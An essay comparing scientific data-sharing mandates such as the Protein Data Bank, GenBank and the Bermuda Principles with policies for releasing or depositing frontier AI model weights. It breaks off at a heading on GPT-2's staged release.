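# Scientific data-sharing mandates as precedents for releasing frontier AI models

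## What is being compared: deposited data and released models

A data-sharing mandate requires researchers to put the data behind their findings into a shared database, usually as a condition of publishing a paper or receiving a grant. Biologists have worked under such rules for protein structures and genetic sequences since the late 1980s. The rules have never been absolute. Journals and funders have allowed delays, made exceptions for companies, limited some data to approved users and occasionally agreed that a result was too dangerous to print in full.

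AI companies and governments now face a seemingly similar question about who else should get a powerful model once a developer has trained it, and how soon. Biologists have more than three decades of practice with data-sharing rules, and someone drafting a rule for AI models would like to draw on it. Whether that is a good idea depends on how much a protein structure in a public archive has in common with an AI model. Both are files that anyone can copy once they are public, but they differ a good deal in what a copy lets its owner do.

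### What the two databases hold

The Protein Data Bank (PDB) is the world's archive of three-dimensional structures of proteins, DNA and RNA that scientists have determined by experiment. It opened in 1971, and since 2003 an international consortium, the Worldwide Protein Data Bank (wwPDB), has run it. wwPDB (2026) reports that the archive passed 250,000 entries in March, after adding more than 20,000 structures the year before.

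The core of each entry is a list of atomic coordinates, three numbers for each atom in the model that give its position in tenths of a nanometre. Unlike a picture in a journal, the list lets a biologist rotate the molecule on a screen, measure the distance between two atoms, or look for a pocket where a drug might bind.

The coordinates are an interpretation, though, and a reader may want to see the data behind them. Most PDB structures come from X-ray crystallography; *Protein Data Bank* (Burley, Berman and colleagues, 2018) put the share at 89.5%. The researcher fires X-rays at a crystal of the protein and records a pattern of spots. Each spot gives a structure factor, a complex number whose amplitude comes from the spot's brightness and whose phase the researcher must estimate by other means. The researcher uses the structure factors to calculate a map of where the electrons are, then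 fits atoms to the map.

To check a structure, a program runs this process backwards. It takes the finished model, calculates the diffraction pattern that such a molecule should produce, and compares it with the measured one. The R-value is the size of the mismatch. According to RCSB PDB's *Crystallographic Structure Factors and Electron Density, Resolution, and R-value*, a guide from the consortium's American partner, a perfect fit scores 0, a random set of atoms about 0.63, and a typical structure about 0.20. Since researchers can keep adjusting a model until it fits, they also set aside about 10% of the measurements beforehand and test the model on those. The resulting score, R-free, is less biased and is typically around 0.26. Both scores measure agreement between a model and its data, so they can be good even if somebody invented the data. An outsider can't calculate either score without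 the measurements, which depositors could leave out until 2008, according to *DCC*, a paper on software for checking structures.

GenBank, run by the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), holds sequences, which give the order of the bases, or chemical letters, in stretches of genetic material. NCBI's news page *Introducing the dbGaP Study Registration System* lists the parts of the October 2026 edition, which add up to about 65 trillion bases in 7 billion records. GenBank and its two partners, the European Nucleotide Archive and the DNA Data Bank of Japan, exchange records every day, so a sequence submitted to one becomes available from all three. Together they form the International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration (INSDC). It started as an informal agreement, and the partners codified its governance only in 2023, well over thirty years after the partnership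 began (Kodama, O'Cathail and colleagues, 2026, *The INSDC specifications*).

Both archives place almost no conditions on the use of their data. The sequence databases' policy, published in *Science* (INSDC, 2002), rules out licences, fees and restrictions on use, and provides for permanent access to every record. PDB data are also free for any use. So when biologists talk about releasing data, they normally mean making them permanently available to everyone for any purpose.

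When a scientist submits data, the database issues an accession number, a permanent identifier for that record. GenBank typically does this within two working days, according to NCBI's *How to submit data to GenBank*. The PDB's version is the PDB ID, traditionally four characters long. Much of the system depends on this number, because a journal editor who knows nothing about crystallography can ask for it and refuse to proceed without it. wwPDB's *Instructions to Journals* warns journals not to accept the internal code for a deposition session in place of a PDB ID.

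### Depositing is not releasing

Deposition puts data into the database, and release lets outsiders see them. The two often happen on different days, because a scientist who has solved a structure may not want rivals to have it before the paper is out.

The databases therefore offer a hold, an agreed period in which the record exists and has an accession number but stays hidden. A PDB depositor can choose immediate release, a fixed date, or release when the article appears, but no hold can last more than a year. In the sequence databases, a held record has the status "private" until its release date. Publication can bring the release date forward in both systems. GenBank's staff release a sequence early if its accession number appears in print or online, and wwPDB counts even a preprint that cites a held entry as a publication.

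During the hold, the PDB's staff check the entry and give the depositor a confidential validation report. wwPDB wants journals to require this report with the manuscript, so that referees can read it before the structure is public. A rule for AI could also use the time between deposit and release. A developer might have to deposit a model with a testing institute months before anyone else could use it, or even if no one else ever could. Whether a model should be deposited and whether it should be released are separate decisions, and a draft rule that combines them will probably get one of them wrong.

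### Three ways to require it

The databases themselves can compel very little. wwPDB has a model rule for journals, under which authors must deposit coordinates and experimental data, put the PDB ID in the manuscript and agree to release on publication. But wwPDB can only suggest the rule, so it relies on journals and funders, which have leverage over authors, to adopt it. The history of how they came to adopt such rules begins in earnest with guidelines that crystallographers published in 1989.

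A journal's leverage comes from its power to reject papers. Rejection is a serious threat to an academic, but editors have no power over a scientist who doesn't want to publish, and little over one whose paper is already out.

Funders enforce deposition through grant money, so their requirements can extend beyond published work. Burley and colleagues report that many funders require deposition of structures that never appear in a paper. These requirements bind only those who take the grant.

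A law binds people whether or not they want a publication or a grant, and the state can punish those who ignore it. Laws are also slower to write and harder to amend than journal or funder rules, and they apply only within the state's borders. The distinction matters more for AI than for biology. Journals and funders were responsible for most data sharing in biology, but they may have no leverage over a company that trains a model with its own investors' money and sells access to it, because the company needs neither.

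### What a developer releases

A modern AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively small amount of code that uses them. During training, the developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. Anyone with the weights, the code and enough hardware can run the model.

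With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers. Users send questions or tasks through a website or programming interface and get the output back. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that the host can monitor use, limit how much anyone uses the model, and block a user at any time. Users, however, have to hand over possibly sensitive material and may find that the model has changed without notice.

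In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone may download, run and modify them. Users usually modify a model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data. Some developers also offer fine-tuning on hosted models, on their own terms. A local copy gives the user privacy, because the developer can't see what the user does with it, and it stays the same unless the user changes it.

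Public model weights can be much harder to use than PDB data. The compressed coordinate file for a single protein can be around 300 kilobytes, and any laptop can open it. The entire PDB archive came to 1,583 gigabytes in January 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters, so at one byte each its weights would take up about twice as much space as the whole archive. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the processors needed to run a much smaller open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, would cost at least $200,000 to buy, though a user can rent them instead. The researchers use "release" for whether something is available and "access" for whether people can use it in practice.

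Staged release means widening access in steps, with a decision at each one. A developer might begin with a few outside testers, go on to paying customers, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming has turned up. Not every two-part release is staged. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Franzen (2026) reported at the time, in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, that the company had set 4 November as the date for releasing the weights, and they came out that day. Because the date was fixed in advance, this looks more like a biologist's hold than a staged release.

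As of December 2026, the strongest models on the market are available only through hosted access, and the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first as of 3 December and reports that the open-weight leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a hosted model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These gaps exclude models that the companies have not yet put on sale.

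### Four questions for any precedent

It is easy to find a data-sharing rule that supports whatever one already thinks about AI. Four questions make this harder:

1. **What problem did the rule solve?** If AI models don't have that problem, the rule's success is no reason to copy it.
2. **Who could enforce it?** A rule that worked because editors could reject papers may do nothing to a company that doesn't submit any.
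3. **What harm could release do?** Scientists could afford to make openness the default where the worst outcome was a lost race or a wasted year.
4. **Could release be undone?** If it could not, every safeguard has to work beforehand, and how much that matters depends on the possible harm.

PDB entry 2HR0 is a protein structure that turned out to be fraudulent. That makes it atypical, but typical entries seldom show what happens when someone wants deposited data withdrawn.

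The entry describes C3b, a protein in the complement system, which is part of the body's immune defences. According to RCSB PDB's *2HR0*, six researchers deposited it on 19 July 2006 and the archive released it on 31 October, 104 days later. Their letter in *Nature* used the structure to draw conclusions about how complement switches on and how the body regulates it. A reader who doubted those conclusions, or wanted to build on them, needed the coordinates. The mandate solved that problem rather well here, since the entry also included structure factors, which the archive did not yet require.

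A journal can enforce deposition by delaying publication until it receives an ID, but enforcement after publication was weak and slow. In December 2009 the University of Alabama at Birmingham announced plans to retract 12 PDB entries after an investigation. Retraction Watch's *Nature retracts paper six years after it was flagged for fraud* (2016) recounts that the investigation held one author, H.M. Krishna Murthy, solely responsible for the fraudulent data. But the university could not remove entry 2HR0 itself. The archive removed it from its current holdings on 13 January 2016, only after *Nature* had retracted the associated letter. RCSB PDB reports that seven of Murthy's other structures stayed up until the US Office of Research Integrity, which investigates scientific misconduct, sent a formal request in April 2018.

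What harm did the six years do? Probably some wasted work, by people who planned experiments around a shape they had no good reason to believe in. That is a real cost, but it is a small one to set against the benefit of having a quarter of a million structures open to inspection. (Some biological results are far more dangerous than an ordinary protein structure, and scientists have treated them differently.)

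The archive didn't really try to undo the release. An obsolete entry is removed from the main collection, but the Japanese partner, PDBj, still offers the coordinates and structure factors for download on its *Obsolete* page for 2HR0. wwPDB has also saved a dated copy of the whole archive every year since 2005. This is mostly good for science, because anyone who wants to understand the fraud needs the fraudulent data. The sequence databases can withdraw a record from their own sites altogether, for instance when a person's DNA was posted without the right consent. Even then, INSDC concedes that the partners "cannot exercise any control" over what third parties do with data already distributed. A developer that regrets publishing model weights is in the same position, except that a capable model can do much more harm in the wrong hands than atomic coordinates can.

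## How journals and funders made deposition compulsory

For its first 18 years, the Protein Data Bank relied on voluntary deposits. Crystallographers had discussed an archive since the 1960s, when they stored structures on punched cards or magnetic tape and shared them by mail. *The data universe of structural biology* (Berman, Vallat and Lawson, 2020) describes how the archive began; Berman was one of its founders. At a symposium at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in June 1971, Walter Hamilton of Brookhaven National Laboratory offered to house the data. He then flew to England and arranged to collaborate with Olga Kennard, who had founded a similar database for smaller molecules. The archive started with seven structures.

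Nobody had to contribute data to the archive. Tom Koetzle, who took over after Hamilton died in 1973, wrote to protein crystallographers to tell them it existed and ask for their data. By 1979 it held 53 structures. A single structure could take years to work out, and whoever had the coordinates could keep publishing papers based on them while rivals had only the pictures in the journal. Some researchers published their structures without depositing the coordinates, which stayed in their laboratories and could be lost when someone retired or the laboratory changed computers.

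### Structures: the campaign of the 1980s

In the 1980s a group of crystallographers decided that deposition should be a condition of publication. Richard Dickerson, whose laboratory had solved some of the first atomic structures of DNA, wrote to colleagues and journals. Fred Richards, who had invented the optical device that crystallographers used to build their models, collected almost 200 signatures on a petition asking editors to adopt the rule. The archive held only 365 structures in 1989, so the signers were probably a good share of the people the rule would bind.

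It took longer to agree on what authors should have to deposit. Several committees worked on this from about 1982, including one at the International Union of Crystallography (IUCr), the field's worldwide scientific body. The result was the IUCr's one-page *Policy on Publication and the Deposition of Data from Crystallographic Studies* (1989).

The policy matched the deposit to the claims in the paper. An author who described only the path of the protein chain had to supply one position per amino acid, the chain's building block, while one whose argument relied on finer detail had to supply the full list of coordinates. The measured diffraction data had to extend to the resolution stated in the paper. Papers purely about methods were exempt, even if the authors had solved a structure along the way. Readers could therefore check what an author had claimed, and the author didn't have to hand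 over much more than that.

The drafters also had to settle a dispute about timing. They accepted that early results might be wrong in detail and that investigators deserved a chance to finish interpreting their data. But they thought that protecting authors indefinitely would hurt science and cause data to be lost. They compromised by requiring deposition at once and letting authors ask for a delay in release.

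The enforcement clause was weak. Authors had to state in the paper that they had deposited the data, but the policy did not tell editors to ask for an identifier, so an editor would have had to contact the archive to check this. The IUCr also could not make outside journals adopt the policy. It could only recommend that they "be urged" to do so.

It isn't clear how much the policy required. Its text calls for both coordinates and structure factors, but Berman and colleagues describe the structure factors as optional, perhaps because people treated them that way. In 2000 the IUCr recommended making structure factors compulsory and enforced this in its own journals. The PDB began requiring them in 2008.

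The campaign still succeeded. Few journals required deposition before 1989, but eventually virtually all those that published large biological structures did. The National Institute of General Medical Sciences, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), also required its grantees to archive their structures in the PDB.

Journals did not always enforce their deposition rules. IUCr's *Making protein structure coordinates available*, a letter to the editor, agreed that virtually all the relevant journals had adopted the rule, but reported papers without coordinates in *Cell*, *Nature*, *Nature Structural Biology* and *Biochemistry*. Complaints to *Nature Structural Biology* and *Biochemistry* produced the missing coordinates, but the editors of *Cell* and *Nature* did not reply.

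By 1999 the PDB held 10,963 structures, thirty times as many as ten years before. Stronger X-ray sources, better computers and genetic engineering made structures much easier to solve in those years, so the mandate wasn't responsible for most of the growth. But it made solved structures more likely to end up where others could use them.

### Sequences: the database that could not keep up

GenBank arrived at a similar rule because its staff could not type fast enough.

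Walter Goad, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, began a collection of DNA sequences in 1979, which became GenBank in 1982. The NIH had considered two main bids to run the database. Margaret Dayhoff, who compiled a printed atlas of proteins, proposed to gather sequences from volunteers and journals and to distribute them on paper. Goad's team offered online distribution and planned to work with journal editors, who might eventually agree to require deposition. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), a history of data sharing in genomics, explains that Goad's plan suited molecular biologists better because they would still earn credit by publishing papers. A journal mandate took most of the decade to arrive.

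In the meantime, GenBank's staff searched the journals for figures containing sequences and typed the sequences in. *Electronic Data Publishing in GenBank*, a 1992 insider account by Cinkosky, Fickett and colleagues, reports that the staff processed about 1.38 million bases in 1984, and that a sequence took more than a year on average to get from the printed page into the database. The backlog was growing as biologists were coming to depend on the data.

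Faster typing would have solved only part of the problem. Journals had begun to limit the space they gave to sequences, so authors left out the parts they considered dull, such as stretches that don't code for protein, and a database copied from print could not include them. In 1986 US agencies began to discuss sequencing the entire human genome, which would produce at least a thousand times as much data as GenBank held.

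The staff decided to separate the data from the article. Researchers would send sequences straight to the database in electronic form, and the article would refer readers to the entry. To get researchers to do this, the staff asked the editors of the journals that printed the most sequences to require submission before publication.

The editors had a selfish reason to agree. Pages of A, C, G and T were expensive to print, and hardly anyone could use them without a computer. Requiring researchers to deposit sequences in GenBank freed those pages for other articles. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), a leading American journal, announced its deposition requirement in a 1989 notice. By 1992, according to Maxson Jones and colleagues, at least 36 journals had made deposition a condition of publication.

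*Nature* held out against compulsory deposition. Its editor, John Maddox, thought molecular biology too competitive and too commercially valuable for such a rule, and did not believe a journal had the authority to impose one. As a result, some published sequences took a year or more to reach the public databases. Maddox had a point about authority, since an editor's job is to decide what to print, and it's a stretch to extend that to what scientists must give to a third party. But most other editors seem to have decided that a paper without its data was incomplete, which made requiring deposition part of deciding what to print.

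The staff also made submission easy. They wrote free software for preparing entries and helped set up the exchange with the European and Japanese databases, so researchers had to submit only once. Other programs checked for biological errors, such as a "stop" signal in the middle of a stretch labeled as coding for protein. Submitters could also ask for their data to be withheld until their article came out.

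The effect was quick. Within a year a significant share of the data was arriving in electronic form before the article appeared. By 1992 about 95% came directly from researchers. In 1990 the staff processed ten times as many bases as in 1984, and the average delay had fallen to two weeks. Cinkosky and colleagues put the cost at $10 per base in 1984 and 10 cents in 1990. (The first figure looks too high, since it implies a bill of nearly $14 million for a year's typing. But the cost clearly fell a long way.)

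It's hard to tell how much of this was due to the journals, because their rule, the software and the new database arrived at about the same time. NCBI's *GenBank* (2002), a handbook chapter, attributes the near disappearance of copying from print "in part" to the journals' requirement. The databases' scientific advisers were less cautious in a letter to journal editors, written after a May 2005 meeting but posted later (Danchin, Fujiyama and colleagues, 2022). They called the strict condition the key to the databases' success. They were asking the editors for more help, so they had reason to flatter. They had just learned that some papers were still appearing without proper accession numbers, and that the sequences in those papers were missing from the databases.

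### The genome project: release as a condition of funding

The Human Genome Project, an international effort to read the complete sequence of human DNA, would generate data for years before it produced any main papers that a journal editor could refuse. If laboratories waited until then to share their data, two of them might unknowingly sequence the same stretch. The pressure to share early therefore had to come from the funders.

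The first attempt was mild. In 1992 the NIH and the US Department of Energy told their grantees to deposit maps and sequences within six months of producing them. This gave researchers time to check their work, get some scientific advantage from it and apply for patents, and hardly anyone objected.

A much stricter rule came from researchers who studied *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny nematode worm that Sydney Brenner's group in Cambridge adopted as a laboratory animal in the 1960s. Researchers who trained there founded laboratories elsewhere, and by the late 1980s there were about 100 such laboratories. The researchers had divided the worm's anatomy among themselves and exchanged unpublished results, partly through a newsletter, the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*, to avoid duplicating work.

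In 1983 John Sulston, one of the Cambridge group, began a physical map of the worm's genome by working out the order of thousands of overlapping pieces of DNA. One or two laboratories could produce the pieces, but matching them to known genes took the whole community, so Sulston sent out the map while it was still incomplete, at first on magnetic tape. Robert Waterston of Washington University in St. Louis became the main partner, and around 1990 the two laboratories moved from mapping to sequencing.

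Even these enthusiasts held back unfinished sequence until 1993, because it contained too many errors for others to build on. Then new software got better at assembling fragments and estimating how likely each base was to be wrong. In late 1994, more confident in their raw data, Sulston and Waterston began posting unfinished sequence daily. They also had less to lose than researchers who worked on human disease, because worm proteins such as insulin had no market.

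In February 1996 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, gathered about 50 of the genome project's scientists and administrators in Bermuda. Sulston and Waterston proposed that the human genome project adopt the worm laboratories' practice, and by the end of the meeting Sulston had written a set of principles on a whiteboard.

The U.S. Department of Energy's summary of the Bermuda Principles, in *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data*, is less strict than the 24-hour rule people usually remember. *Bermuda's Legacy* (Contreras, 2010), for instance, describes an agreement to release all sequence within 24 hours of generating it. The department's summary says that large publicly funded centres should put all their human sequence in the public domain and submit finished sequence to the databases immediately. For unfinished sequence it says "as soon as possible", and adds that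 some centres would automatically release any assembled stretch longer than 1,000 bases every day.

Practice was looser still. A month before the meeting, Sulston's own centre was posting its data weekly, and in 1997 some centres managed it only once a quarter. Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that daily release was partly an aspiration, and that this helped the principles to last because a centre could fall short of the standard without leaving the project. Release well before publication mattered more than daily release, so anyone copying the Bermuda Principles for AI should follow the centres' practice rather than the 24-hour deadline.

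A second Bermuda meeting, in 1997, reaffirmed the principles and added more practical rules. Finished sequence should have no more than about one error in 10,000 bases. A centre could reserve a region of the genome for at most a year, and could reserve only roughly three times as much as it had released the year before. A centre that withheld its data would therefore lose the right to reserve new regions, without anyone having to bring a case against it.

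### What daily release was for

The first purpose was coordination. If everyone could see what the others had sequenced, they could avoid duplicating it and spot each other's mistakes. The centres also had to release data before they had time to exploit them, which reassured smaller laboratories that a few large ones wouldn't take the best discoveries for themselves.

The other purpose was to keep raw sequence out of patents. In 1991 the NIH had applied for patents on hundreds of gene fragments whose functions nobody knew. The US patent office rejected the first applications, and the NIH eventually gave up, but several companies were filing similar claims. Many geneticists feared that a researcher working on several genes at once would soon need permission from a long list of patent owners.

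An inventor can patent only something new, so a patent examiner can reject a claim on a sequence that is already public, which counts as "prior art". By releasing a sequence the day they had it, the centres could stop others from later patenting the bare sequence. They did not stop patents on genes with a known use, at least in the United States, and many at the Bermuda meetings hoped that free raw sequence would lead to more such patents.

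Some companies also wanted sequence data made public. In 1994 the drug company Merck announced that it would pay for Waterston's laboratory to sequence large numbers of human gene fragments and put them in GenBank within 48 hours, with no special access for Merck. By August 1995 the laboratory had released about 163,000 sequences. Merck made its money from drugs, so it could give the sequences away. It also gained if competitors couldn't patent them, because broad patents on gene fragments could have hindered its drug development.

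### Objections and resistance

Maynard Olson, who had led the mapping of the yeast genome, boycotted the 1996 meeting. Olson supported open access and did not want to patent sequences, but thought scientists needed more than a day to find out whether a machine was working or a technician had made a mistake. Olson also complained that the organisers had turned a technical question into a moral one. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, who ran a sequencing institute in Maryland, argued in *Science* against imposing nightly release on every laboratory, though they did not object to centres choosing it.

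These were reasonable objections, and the organisers answered them only in part. They dealt with the risk to users by labelling unfinished data as such and keeping them apart from the finished sequence. This did less for scientists who disliked, as one participant put it, "baring their soul on a nightly basis".

It is also doubtful that everyone agreed. According to the official summary, all participants endorsed the principles. Francis Collins, who directed the NIH's part of the project, wrote "endorsed unanimously" in one place in the meeting notes and "I think we agreed" in another. Olson doubted that even a majority had agreed. In any case, most participants had no power to commit their governments or funders to anything.

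Funders turned the principles into a mandate. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust together paid for about 90% of the project's human sequencing. The Trust made the principles a condition of its grants in 1996, and the NIH's genome centre added a version to its own sequencing grants that April. Scientists who disagreed then had to comply or find other funding.

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 gives universities and small companies the first right to patent what they invent with federal money. The NIH could require grantees to release sequence, but it could not forbid them to patent it without a formal exception to the Act, which it never sought. Instead, it told grantees that raw sequence was inappropriate material for a patent, warned that it would monitor their filings, and relied on quick release to discourage them. This seems to have been enough, as grantees appear not to have filed patents on raw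 sequence.

The conflict with patent policy was sharper outside the United States. American inventors could apply for a patent up to a year after making a discovery public. Many other countries had no such grace period, so a German or French scientist who released a gene sequence might have immediately lost the right to patent the gene, even with good evidence of what it did.

Germany's research ministry, however, had promised eight drug and chemical companies early access to the German project's data in return for funding a patenting and licensing agency. A laboratory could keep its data confidential for up to six months, and the companies then had access for three months before the public did. In March 1997 Collins and a colleague at the US Department of Energy wrote to the ministry that Germany would not be part of the Human Genome Project if it kept this policy. André Rosenthal, who led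 the German sequencing consortium, threatened to turn down a grant of nearly 20 million marks. By the 1998 meeting the ministry had exempted the sequencing laboratories. It kept the arrangement for other German genome laboratories until 2004, and later said that it could not trace any patents to it.

Japan and France worked around the problem less publicly. Japan's funding agency collected finished sequence every three months and spent about three more months checking it. The Americans and British sent a stern letter in 1998. The agency never adopted a new rule, but it let Yoshiyuki Sakaki, who led the main sequencing group, release data under an unwritten understanding. The French national centre released sequence from its own projects daily but could not promise to do so for its work with other French laboratories. China joined the project in 1999 on condition that it follow the data-release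 rules.

The Germans had given way because they wanted to stay in the project. If they had refused, they could still have downloaded the public data, but they would have lost their place among the scientists sequencing the human genome. That threat was strong against people who cared about their place, but it would have meant very little to a company that wanted to sequence the genome by itself, as one set out to do in 1998.

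### From one project to every grant

The NIH extended the idea well beyond genomics. From October 2003 it required applicants who asked for $500,000 or more in direct costs in any year to submit a plan for sharing their data or explain why they couldn't. Its Genomic Data Sharing Policy, issued in 2014, covered large-scale genomic data from humans and other organisms, and set rules on where researchers should submit the data and on the consent of people whose DNA they used. The Data Management and Sharing Policy, in force since January 2023, replaced the 2003 policy and dropped the money threshold. Anyone whose NIH-funded work generates scientific data now has to submit a plan, and the NIH expects them to share the data by the time they publish or by the end of the grant, whichever comes first. The approved plan becomes a condition of the award. Because the policy covers all of biomedicine,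 it can't name one database and list exactly which data belong in it, as the IUCr did. It is also much harder to check whether someone has carried out a plan than whether a manuscript contains a PDB ID.

### What made compulsion work, and what an AI developer lacks

Each of these mandates used a shared database that already existed. The PDB was 18 years old when the IUCr told authors to use it, and GenBank was about seven when PNAS printed its notice. An editor can't reasonably require authors to deposit data unless there is an obvious place to put the data and someone there to issue an accession number.

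Developers who want to publish their AI models already have a place to deposit them. Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts model weights for download, does roughly for open-weight models what the Protein Data Bank does for proteins. It would not suit a rule that required deposition without release. Whoever held the unreleased weights of several leading developers would be an extremely attractive target for thieves and would need a level of security that no protein archive has needed.

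Deposition in biology also took little effort or money, because authors already had the file, the software was free, and submission was quick compared with the months or years of work behind it. More importantly, authors kept what they valued most, which was credit for the discovery. That credit still came from the paper, and a temporary hold could protect the data until the paper was out. The serious fights began when the Bermuda Principles removed that protection.

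Copying model weights also costs little compared with training the model, but losing control of them may be expensive. The Bermuda scientists asked only for raw sequence, an early ingredient of drugs and tests that companies could still patent and sell. For a company that sells hosted access, the weights are much closer to the finished drug, because customers are paying for what the weights can do. Merck's example suggests that some companies will support openness anyway, if they make their money from something else and would like a rival's product to be free. That gives particular companies a reason to release particular models, but a mandate has to cover the others as well.

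A developer would give up far less by depositing weights with a testing institute barred from sharing them than by publishing them. In that respect, depositing is closer to what the biologists' rules required of authors, provided that the institute can keep the files safe.

A mandate also needs a checkpoint that everyone must pass, such as journal publication. GenBank operated for years before most authors sent it anything, and they began submitting data directly once editors asked them to and decent submission software was available. Someone also has to check that authors comply, as the missing coordinates in *Cell* and *Nature* showed.

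Journals and funders could require biologists to deposit their data, but a frontier AI developer usually depends on neither. When a government pays for a model, directly or by supplying the computers, the Bermuda Principles are a close precedent, and the funder could write release into the contract. For other models, a legislature would have to require deposition, most obviously as a condition of selling the model in its country. The German case suggests that this can work if the developer can't bear to lose the market. If a small country tried it alone, the developer might stop selling there.

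Finally, the biologists did much of the persuading before they forced anyone to share data. They didn't need to convince everyone, and they didn't convince Olson or the German ministry. But leading people in the field had signed the crystallographers' petition, and the genome project's two largest funders supported Sulston and Waterston. Once the most prominent data producers and the people who could enforce sharing agreed, they could pressure the rest.

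AI developers have no such agreement about open weights. Some publish their models by choice. Others refuse for commercial reasons, or because they think a powerful model would be dangerous in public hands, and some of them may be right. The arguments at Bermuda were about errors, credit and patents, so the losers could accept the rule without believing it would hurt anyone. In 1989 the IUCr could enforce its rule by asking authors for one sentence in their papers, because so many of them already wanted the rule. A law on model weights would need inspectors and penalties from the start.

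## How long release may be delayed

A 1989 compromise among crystallographers let authors ask for their deposited data to be withheld for a time. *Deposition and release of macromolecular structural data* (Baker and Saenger, 1999) reports that the limit was one year for atomic coordinates and four years for structure factors. Without a hold, a rival could have downloaded the coordinates on the day a paper came out and written the follow-up paper before its authors did.

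The four-year hold is harder to defend, because it let authors publish a structure and hide the evidence for it for years. The Protein Data Bank (1999) reported in its newsletter that by November 1998 it had released about 2,000 files of structure factors and was holding another 1,300, or roughly two in every five. (One of the most popular uses of the stored files, according to the staff, was to replace copies that crystallographers had mislaid in their own laboratories.)

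### How the holds ended

By late 1997, depositors were requesting the one-year hold on coordinates for more than 75% of new entries, according to *Protein Data Bank Deposits* (Sussman, 1998), a letter to *Science* from the head of the archive.

In 1998, journals including *Nature*, *Science* and PNAS began to require data release at publication. The archive made this practical on 9 July by introducing the Layered Release Protocol, which let depositors choose "release on publication" so that readers could get the data at the same time as the article. By December, depositors had asked for a hold on fewer than 22% of the 813 entries submitted through the new software. By January 1999 the share was about 20%.

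Attitudes had probably changed less than Sussman thought when he saw a profound change in these figures. Authors who wanted to publish in those journals no longer had much choice. The older software also seems to have offered no way to time release to the article, so some people who asked for a year's hold in 1997 may only have wanted to wait for their paper. Opinion certainly hadn't moved as far as behaviour. In a poll by *Nature Structural Biology*, 33% opposed ending the hold on coordinates, and Baker and Saenger judged from their consultations that the field was still evenly split.

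Baker and Saenger, then the IUCr's president and the chair of its commission on large biological molecules, had a serious argument for keeping some delay. Companies were solving a growing number of structures, and without a hold they might stop publishing or move to journals that didn't ask for data. Either way, science would lose the structures. They proposed shorter holds of six months for coordinates and a year for structure factors. The IUCr went slightly further in 2000, when its revised *Guidelines for the deposition and release of macromolecular coordinate and experimental data* made release on publication the normal practice and allowed at most six months' delay for either kind of data.

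The archive's present rule is even stricter, since publication ends a hold whatever date the author chose. By then the author has credit for the structure, so a longer hold could protect only a head start on the next paper. The journals evidently decided that they didn't owe authors that as well.

### Release now, publish first

The genome centres couldn't protect their work by delaying release, because under the Bermuda Principles they released sequence long before they had a paper. Their funders instead tried to protect them by reserving publication of the first large-scale analysis for the centre that produced the data, although anyone could use the data at once.

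*Revisiting Bermuda* (Powledge, 2003) describes the data-release rules at the NIH's National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). Large centres had to release assembled stretches of more than 2,000 bases within 24 hours and raw fragments within a week. Outsiders could do anything with these data except publish a complete genome assembly or a similar large-scale analysis.

Some researchers wrote papers on other groups' sequence data anyway. Francis Collins, who directed NHGRI, told Powledge about papers on an organism's sequence by people who had produced none of it and, in a few cases, hadn't acknowledged where they got it. Reviewers and editors caught some of these papers before publication. A dispute over the parasite *Giardia lamblia* reached the pages of *Science*.

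In January 2003 the Wellcome Trust gathered about 40 data producers, data users, database staff and editors in Fort Lauderdale, Florida. Despite the breaches, they wanted no restriction at all, and NHGRI's next draft policy dropped the existing one. The meeting's report, *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (Wellcome Trust, 2003), explains that guaranteeing producers the first analysis would require restrictions that defeat the purpose of releasing data early.

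They relied on etiquette instead. Producers would publish a project description at the start, listing their planned analyses, so that other scientists knew what to leave alone and had something to cite. Users were expected to respect those plans, though no rule required it. Funders would give the centres enough money to analyse their data as well as produce them. Producers were to accept occasional breaches of the etiquette as a necessary risk.

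The agreement covered only "community resource projects", which funders set up specifically to produce data for everyone. Sean Eddy, a computational biologist who attended, told Powledge that it was meant for "big expensive monopolistic projects". Funders had given most of the sequencing money to a few very large centres, whose obligations in return included releasing their data immediately. Geoffrey Duyk, of the biotechnology company Exelixis, doubted that the distinction between these projects and smaller ones would last, because small laboratories would soon be producing large amounts of data too.

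Because the rules were informal, scientists argued for years about whether data producers had a tacit right to publish first, as Berkeley Lab's *Updating the Genome Data Sharing Agreement* recounts. Even NHGRI wrote in a 2009 news release that the Bermuda and Fort Lauderdale guidelines reserved that right for the sequencing centres, although the Fort Lauderdale report calls for no restrictions on use.

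A workshop in Toronto in May 2009 tried to be more precise. It recommended that producers who wanted a protected period announce it in a document that others could cite. The period should cover only analyses of the whole data set and ideally expire within a year. Outsiders could publish at any time on anything that didn't overlap with the announced plans. The participants also reported that outsiders' papers had rarely affected what producers could publish later, so the etiquette seems to have worked fairly well. *Toward Unrestricted Use of Public Genomic Data* (2019), a paper in *Science* with 50 coauthors, took up the argument again.

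A developer who publishes model weights could ask other researchers for similar courtesy, and many would probably agree. But the request wouldn't restrain the people who make release dangerous, such as fraudsters, because they don't need an editor's approval or a good reputation among geneticists.

By 2014 the NIH had returned to a fixed time limit for releasing data. According to BioCentury's *NIH publishes draft policy on genomic data sharing*, the draft Genomic Data Sharing Policy had the agency release human data within six months of submission or when a journal accepted the first paper, whichever came first. The final policy kept that limit. NIH set the deadlines for submitting data by data type and how far researchers had processed the data. NHGRI summarised the rule for non-human data as public release no later than first publication.

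The six-month clock starts when the data arrive, so it also binds scientists who never publish.

### GPT-2: staged release in 2019

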